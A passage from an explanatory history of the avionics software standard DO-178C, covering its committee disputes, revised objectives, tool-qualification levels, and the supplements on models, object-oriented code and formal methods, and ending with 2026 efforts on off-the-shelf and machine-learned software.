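Pothon gives a milder explanation, that RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the merger partly because some industry representatives feared side effects on projects already using DO-278. Brosgol and Comar say only that the merger was too big a change. Ferrell, who was on the losing side, gives the only account of the votes and of what the FAA's members said. But Pothon confirms that the committee originally intended to merge the documents and that its parent organisations stopped it. The worry about current projects was reasonable, although a transition period might have addressed it without keeping two standards permanently.

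The committee revised DO-278 as a separate document, DO-278A, but made most of the changes to keep it consistent with DO-178C. The supplements and DO-248C, the new edition of the supporting explanations, apply to both.

### Delays and the tool vendors

In April 2010, Brosgol and Comar expected the committee to finish that December. The plenary approved the formal methods supplement in 2010, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), but RTCA did not approve the whole package until December 2011. *DO-178C: What's Next?* (Adams, 2012) puts that approval three years after the expected date. The new core document and the four documents issued with it on tools and techniques totaled about 700 pages.

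Charlotte Adams, a journalist who had long covered avionics software, reported complaints that companies selling software tools had gained too much influence. The new documents covered specifying, designing and writing code in detail. The FAA had few coding experts, and the people who knew most about these subjects often had products to sell in a market that Adams put at $3 billion. One participant told her, "I did not see FAA exercise a lot of control". Some members thought the model-based development supplement in particular had made competition less fair. The agency replied that it knew of these concerns and intended to treat all applicants equally.

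The critics in Adams's account are mostly anonymous, and she does not identify a passage that a vendor shaped to its advantage. Tool vendors certainly had the opportunity, however. Brosgol and Comar list them, including their own employer, as one of the three main groups on the committee. The voting rule prevented vendors from passing a text by themselves, but it did little to stop them on subjects that few other members understood well enough to dispute. Adams also reports that some insiders rated the package at about seven out of ten, and she considers it a substantial improvement on the old guidance.

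### The new core text

DO-178C kept the five levels and most of the objectives. The table compares Brosgol and Comar's counts for DO-178B with those for DO-178C.

| Level | DO-178B | DO-178C | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | Two on parameter data, two on quality assurance, one on code added by tools | None |
| B | 65 | 69 | Two on parameter data, two on quality assurance | None |
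| C | 57 | 62 | Two on parameter data, three on quality assurance | None |
| D | 28 | 26 | One on parameter data | Three on low-level requirements and source code |

Holloway gives 63 for level C, but the changes that Pothon describes add up to 62. The two agree on the other levels.

Most of these additions had some basis in DO-178B. Pothon calls the objectives on quality assurance and on code added by tools "hidden" because DO-178B already required the work but did not list it in its tables. A compiler can produce instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code, and developers had always had to verify these at level A. DO-178C is slightly stricter because it extends this verification to code added by the linker and any other tool that helps produce the final program.

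DO-178C added objectives for parameter data, which are settings that a supplier can keep in a separate file and change without rebuilding the program. Authorities had previously dealt with such files case by case. DO-178C allows a developer to verify the file separately if the developer has shown that the program can handle every permitted value and a file in the wrong form.

The committee stopped requiring level D developers to submit low-level requirements and source code as evidence. DO-178B had required developers to produce both but had required little checking of them, and sellers of off-the-shelf software often refuse to hand them over. However, a level D developer must still be able to regenerate the program later, which is difficult without its source code. The committee added an explanation to DO-248C, and Pothon expected that more explanation would be needed.

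Other changes settled old arguments about wording. The definition of MC/DC now permits the masking form that CAST had accepted in 2001. DO-178B required breaches between software partitions to be "prevented or isolated", which seemed to treat a breach as tolerable. DO-178C requires them to be prevented. The tables now refer to each objective's activities as well as the objective, because many companies had read the standard as just a list of objectives. Developers may still propose other activities.

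DO-178C also clarified the link between software and safety on which Holloway and Graydon's argument depends. During design, programmers often add requirements, called derived requirements, for behaviour that the system's designers did not specify. DO-178C requires them to explain why each derived requirement exists and to pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system.

In 2012, after DO-178C was published, Adams wrote that the FAA still had to train its staff, prepare checklists for inspectors and agree with other authorities on how to apply the text. The FAA and EASA recognised DO-178C in 2013, each in its own document numbered 20-115C.

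## Why the standard was kept technology-neutral, and how the 2011 supplements work

SC-205/WG-71 had to revise the core text and decide how object-oriented programs and code generated from models could comply. It put most of its answers to the second question in separate documents. One of its directives, which Pothon reprints, was to "maintain the technology independent nature" of DO-178B's objectives. A technology-independent objective states a result, such as source code that complies with its requirements, without prescribing a programming language, design method, tool or life cycle.

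### The reasons on record

The directive gives no reason, but DO-178B contains several. Its introduction states that technology will probably evolve and that the document will be revised, and RTCA had told SC-167 to allow for changing methods. The next edition came 19 years later, so a text tied to the languages and tools of 1992 would have been out of date for much of that time.

DO-178B also accepts many life cycles, and RTCA illustrates this with a single product whose four components call for different development sequences. The team takes one component through requirements, design, coding and integration in the usual order. It reuses another from a certified aircraft. A third is simple enough to code directly from the software requirements. The team prototypes the fourth and uses the results to refine its requirements.

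RTCA left some methods out of the main text because they were immature or had limited use in aircraft, but it says it does not mean to "restrict the implementation of any current or future methods". An applicant who wants to use such a method must explain in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification how it affects the development work and the records, and why the system will still meet its safety objectives, and the certification authority must agree.

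Ferrell, whom RTCA lists as a Boeing member of SC-167, wrote in 2008 that the 1992 text "was intended to be technology independent". Pothon in 2012 called this a basic principle of DO-178C. Both descriptions fit the 1992 text, but the reasons given there are practical ones about keeping it usable as methods change. None of those reasons is that neutral objectives catch more errors than specific ones would.

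### A core text with supplements

Because the objectives were technology-neutral, each applicant had to persuade its certification authority that a new technique satisfied them. The committee wanted to settle such questions once for all applicants, but according to Pothon it thought expanding the core text to cover every technique would be impractical, so it wrote supplements instead. A supplement lists the objectives that a developer must add, change or drop when using a particular technique, and gives any further guidance the technique needs. In principle, RTCA and EUROCAE can issue another supplement without changing the core text or the existing supplements.

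| RTCA number | EUROCAE number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | ED-215 | Tool qualification (a standalone document) |
| DO-331 | ED-218 | Model-based development and verification |
| DO-332 | ED-217 | Object-oriented technology and related techniques |
| DO-333 | ED-216 | Formal methods |

These pairs come from EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Pothon's paper swaps the EUROCAE numbers of DO-331 and DO-333.

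EASA expects applicants to apply a supplement whenever they use the technique it covers, and always together with DO-178C. A team that generates code from a model and then proves properties of that code needs both DO-331 and DO-333, and its plan must state which objectives from which document apply to each component. As an exception, companies with established DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software, without the supplements, if EASA has already accepted their use of the technique on a certified project and they meet several other conditions.

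Model-based development shows why a technique might need its own objectives. A model is an abstract description of the software, often a diagram, from which a tool can generate code. Brosgol and Comar, describing the drafts of February 2010, distinguish specification models, which express high-level requirements, from design models, which express low-level requirements and the software's architecture. If a team generates both its code and its tests from one model, a mistake in the model will appear in both, and the tests will pass. The draft supplement calls for requirements at a level above the model so that the team can check the model against them.

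Engineers can also simulate a model before any code exists. EASA allows simulation to count towards certification, but the applicant must name each review or analysis objective that it will help to satisfy and justify the choice in detail. Ordinary reviews and analyses must cover the rest.

### Object-oriented programs

An object-oriented program groups data and the procedures that work on them, called methods, into objects. A class is a template for objects of one kind. A programmer can derive a subclass that inherits the parent class's methods and may replace some of them. Code written for the parent also accepts objects of the subclass, and the program selects which version of a method to call at run time.

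Object-oriented design makes certification harder in two ways. Safety analysts trace each requirement to the function that carries it out, but an object-oriented program may spread that function over several classes. A reviewer reading a call in the source code also may not be able to tell which version of the method will run.

NASA and the FAA had explored these problems in workshops, and in 2000 a group with members from NASA, BF Goodrich, Boeing and elsewhere began a best-practices handbook. Elliott reports that this work stopped in 2005. The committee's object-oriented subgroup expected to correct and expand the handbook, but this caused "substantial discord", and after two years of little progress the subgroup had become the committee's "problem child". New people joined at a plenary in Vienna and changed its direction. The subgroup dropped the handbook, which left it without an organising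 idea until, with three compiler specialists who knew formal language theory, it adopted type theory. In type theory, a type is the set of values a program may legally give an object.

The plenary approved the main text in Paris in October 2009 and the accompanying questions and answers in Marseille in June 2010. Even so, Elliott writes that "revisionists" were attacking the supplement at the November 2010 plenary. He gives the only account of the dispute, and his wording suggests he favoured the new direction.

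Elliott's example shows the kind of error the subgroup had in mind. A class called SpeedController has a method, adjustSpeed, that changes the speed by a given amount. The speed is never negative, and after a positive adjustment it cannot be zero. Another method, timeToGo, divides a distance by the speed to find the journey time, so a distance of 100 at a speed of 10 takes 10 units of time.

A programmer then derives a subclass, AutoSpeedController, that manages the speed itself. Its new method, setSpeed, takes the desired speed. The old adjustSpeed is no longer needed, so the programmer leaves it empty. But some code written for the parent class still calls adjustSpeed, which now does nothing, so the speed stays at zero. When the program next calls timeToGo, that method divides by zero and raises an exception. Elliott's slides open with the Ariane 5 rocket lost in June 1996 after an exception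 that its software did not handle.

Ordinary checks could easily miss this. The code still compiles, because adjustSpeed exists and takes the right kind of argument. Structural coverage may not help either, because an empty method has no statements to leave untested, and tests of the parent class may already have run every line of timeToGo.

The supplement's remedy rests on a principle that the computer scientist Barbara Liskov stated in 1987: anything provable about objects of a type should also hold for objects of its subtypes. SpeedController satisfies the rule about positive adjustments and AutoSpeedController breaks it, so the subclass is not a safe substitute. In the draft that Brosgol and Comar quote, developers must check each subclass that the program uses in place of its parent, and may do so in any of three ways:

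- They can prove that the substitution is safe. Here the proof would fail, because nothing in the empty method raises the speed.
- They can run all the parent's tests on the subclass. A test that adds 10 to the speed and expects a result above zero would fail.
- They can go to every place where the program calls a method and test every version that could run there. This would include the empty adjustSpeed, and the testers would see that the speed had not changed.

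The check works only if someone has written the rule down. If none of the parent's tests verifies the speed after an adjustment, AutoSpeedController will pass them all. The last option, which Brosgol and Comar call "pessimistic testing", can also require many test cases, such as 100 for 20 calls that could each reach five versions of a method. Elliott expected the principle to reduce testing overall, because a team could plan its tests around the class hierarchy and reuse results.

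DO-332 also covers techniques that often accompany object-oriented programming. One is allocating memory while the program runs. Developers who do this must show, among other things, that memory will not run out or break up into pieces too small to use. Another is running a program on a virtual machine, a layer of software that interprets instructions. DO-178B's objectives generally apply to code, but those instructions can look like data, so the draft supplement requires developers to verify as code any data that the virtual machine executes.

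### Formal proof and tests on the target computer

DO-178B already had a short passage on formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to specify and verify software. It describes three degrees of rigour: a formal specification without proofs, one with proofs done by hand, and one with proofs that a computer generates or checks. It also says that formal methods, at their most thorough, could be equivalent to an exhaustive analysis of a system against its requirements. But the passage does not say which objectives a proof could satisfy, so an applicant had to work out with its certification authority what credit a proof would earn. According to Pothon, one improvement that industry wanted from the revision was a clear statement that formal methods are acceptable.

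Brosgol and Comar describe a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model has a mathematically exact meaning, and the analysis must be sound, so that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. A sound tool analyzing timeToGo would warn about the division unless it could prove that the speed is never zero. It may also warn about safe code, which takes engineers time to check but does not cause an error to be missed.

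Under the draft supplement, a team may use a proof about the source code to show that the program complies with its low-level requirements for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs a tester chose. But the aircraft runs object code compiled from the source, so the team must also show that the properties it proved still hold after compilation.

Even then, the team has to test the program on the target computer, the one that will fly. A proof relies on assumptions about how the processor, memory and connected equipment behave, and it cannot show that the actual hardware meets them. If a sensor delivers its readings in a different format from the one in the model, the program will get the wrong number even though the proof is valid. Brosgol and Comar therefore present proof and testing as complementary.

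### Qualifying the tools

A team that relies on a proof tool or a code generator also needs a reason to trust it. Under DO-178B, a team had to qualify a tool if it replaced, reduced or automated some of the required work and nobody verified its output. RTCA recognised two kinds. A development tool, such as a code generator, can put errors into the airborne software, so its makers normally had to meet the same objectives as the makers of that software. A verification tool can only miss errors, so the team just had to show that it did its stated job under normal conditions.

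According to Pothon, the committee considered these rules unnecessarily hard to apply and too vague about how tools differ. The rules also did not account for how much a team relied on a verification tool. Brosgol and Comar give the example of a proof tool. If a team uses it only to verify source code, an error in the tool affects only that check. The same error could do more damage if the team also relies on the tool's proofs to cut back on robustness testing, which feeds the program abnormal inputs.

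DO-178C replaces DO-178B's two kinds of tools with three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error. Criterion 2 covers tools that could miss an error and whose results the team uses to justify reducing other work. Criterion 3 covers other tools that could miss an error. The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

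| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In Brosgol and Comar's summary, the top three TQLs correspond to software levels A, B and C. TQL-5 requires checking the tool against its operational requirements, and TQL-4 adds complete requirements, a description of the tool's architecture and more verification. In the example, a level A team would qualify the proof tool to TQL-5 if it used the tool only on its source code, but to TQL-4 if it also used the tool to reduce its robustness testing.

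DO-330 lists the objectives for each level. The committee made it a standalone document because it contains a complete set of objectives for tools, whereas a supplement amends the objectives for airborne software. Pothon adds that makers of cars, spacecraft or medical devices could also use it.

### How neutral the objectives are

MC/DC is the obvious exception to technology neutrality, because the level A objectives require it by name and any alternative method would still have to achieve it.

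DO-178B also rests on less visible assumptions about how software is developed. Ferrell says that it reflected the best practice of its day. Brosgol and Comar say that it does not dictate a language, notation or tool, but they think it implies a traditional way of building programs, in which developers compile source code, link it and run the result. Many of its objectives also assume that a project has low-level requirements and source code that a person can compare with them.

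Elliott wrote that his colleagues deliberately kept the DO-332 supplement independent of any one programming language, but that "some biases crept in" because they concentrated on Ada, Java and C++. They thought they had also allowed for functional languages, which build programs mainly from mathematical functions, but he wrote, "We'll find out in 10 years."

Neutrality also makes DO-178C harder for newcomers to apply. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), companies with little certification experience, particularly drone makers, can find the standard's objectives abstract and hard to turn into engineering tasks. Established suppliers have developed their own methods over decades. In 2023, EUROCAE set up another group, WG-127, to write a separate software standard for lower-risk aircraft and uses, and planned to release a draft for comment in 2026.

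So the objectives are neutral within limits. A company can choose among languages, notations and life cycles as long as it can show a path from written requirements through readable code to a tested program. Techniques that depart from this path need new objectives, as inheritance did, and for some software a company can't show such a path at all.

### Off-the-shelf and machine-learned software in 2026

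Off-the-shelf and open-source programs often lack the records that DO-178C calls for, because their developers were not writing for aviation. DO-178B let an applicant reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering, or seek credit for a program's service history. In 2019, RTCA and EUROCAE asked whether their software standards suited developers of unmanned aircraft. The resulting study led to a new joint committee, SC-240/WG-117, and a planned supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, DO-395/ED-337.

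RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) splits the supplement into two releases so that part of it can appear sooner. The first covers levels C and D, and the second adds A and B. The document also moved the deadline for the first release from October 2022 to June 2024 and assigned the committee a separate report on service history, which is to record the points members could not agree on. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of the supplement in early 2025. In August 2026, its *WG-117 SG-2* page still listed the supplement as a draft, though the target date of 30 June had passed.

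The committee has also agreed to revise DO-330, DO-331 and the supporting explanations in DO-248C, with new editions due in 2029 and 2030. EUROCAE's list does not include the core text, although Elliott had heard "rumblings about DO-178D" as early as 2011.

Machine learning is a harder case. Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives good answers on example pictures. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole network, but nobody writes a low-level requirement for an individual weight, so the weight cannot be traced to one. Structural coverage also loses most of its value. The code that runs the network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a single picture may exercise nearly all of it, so a network trained on the wrong pictures could still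 achieve full coverage.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint group on AI in aviation, G-34/WG-114, in 2019. Its taxonomy, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2024), defines terms but deliberately gives no objectives or guidance. The group's main document, ED-324, is a process standard for developing and certifying aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning. The group released a draft for comment in the summer of 2025, and EASA cited it in a proposal on AI assurance that was open for comment until March 2026. In its annual report, EUROCAE gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for publication. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.
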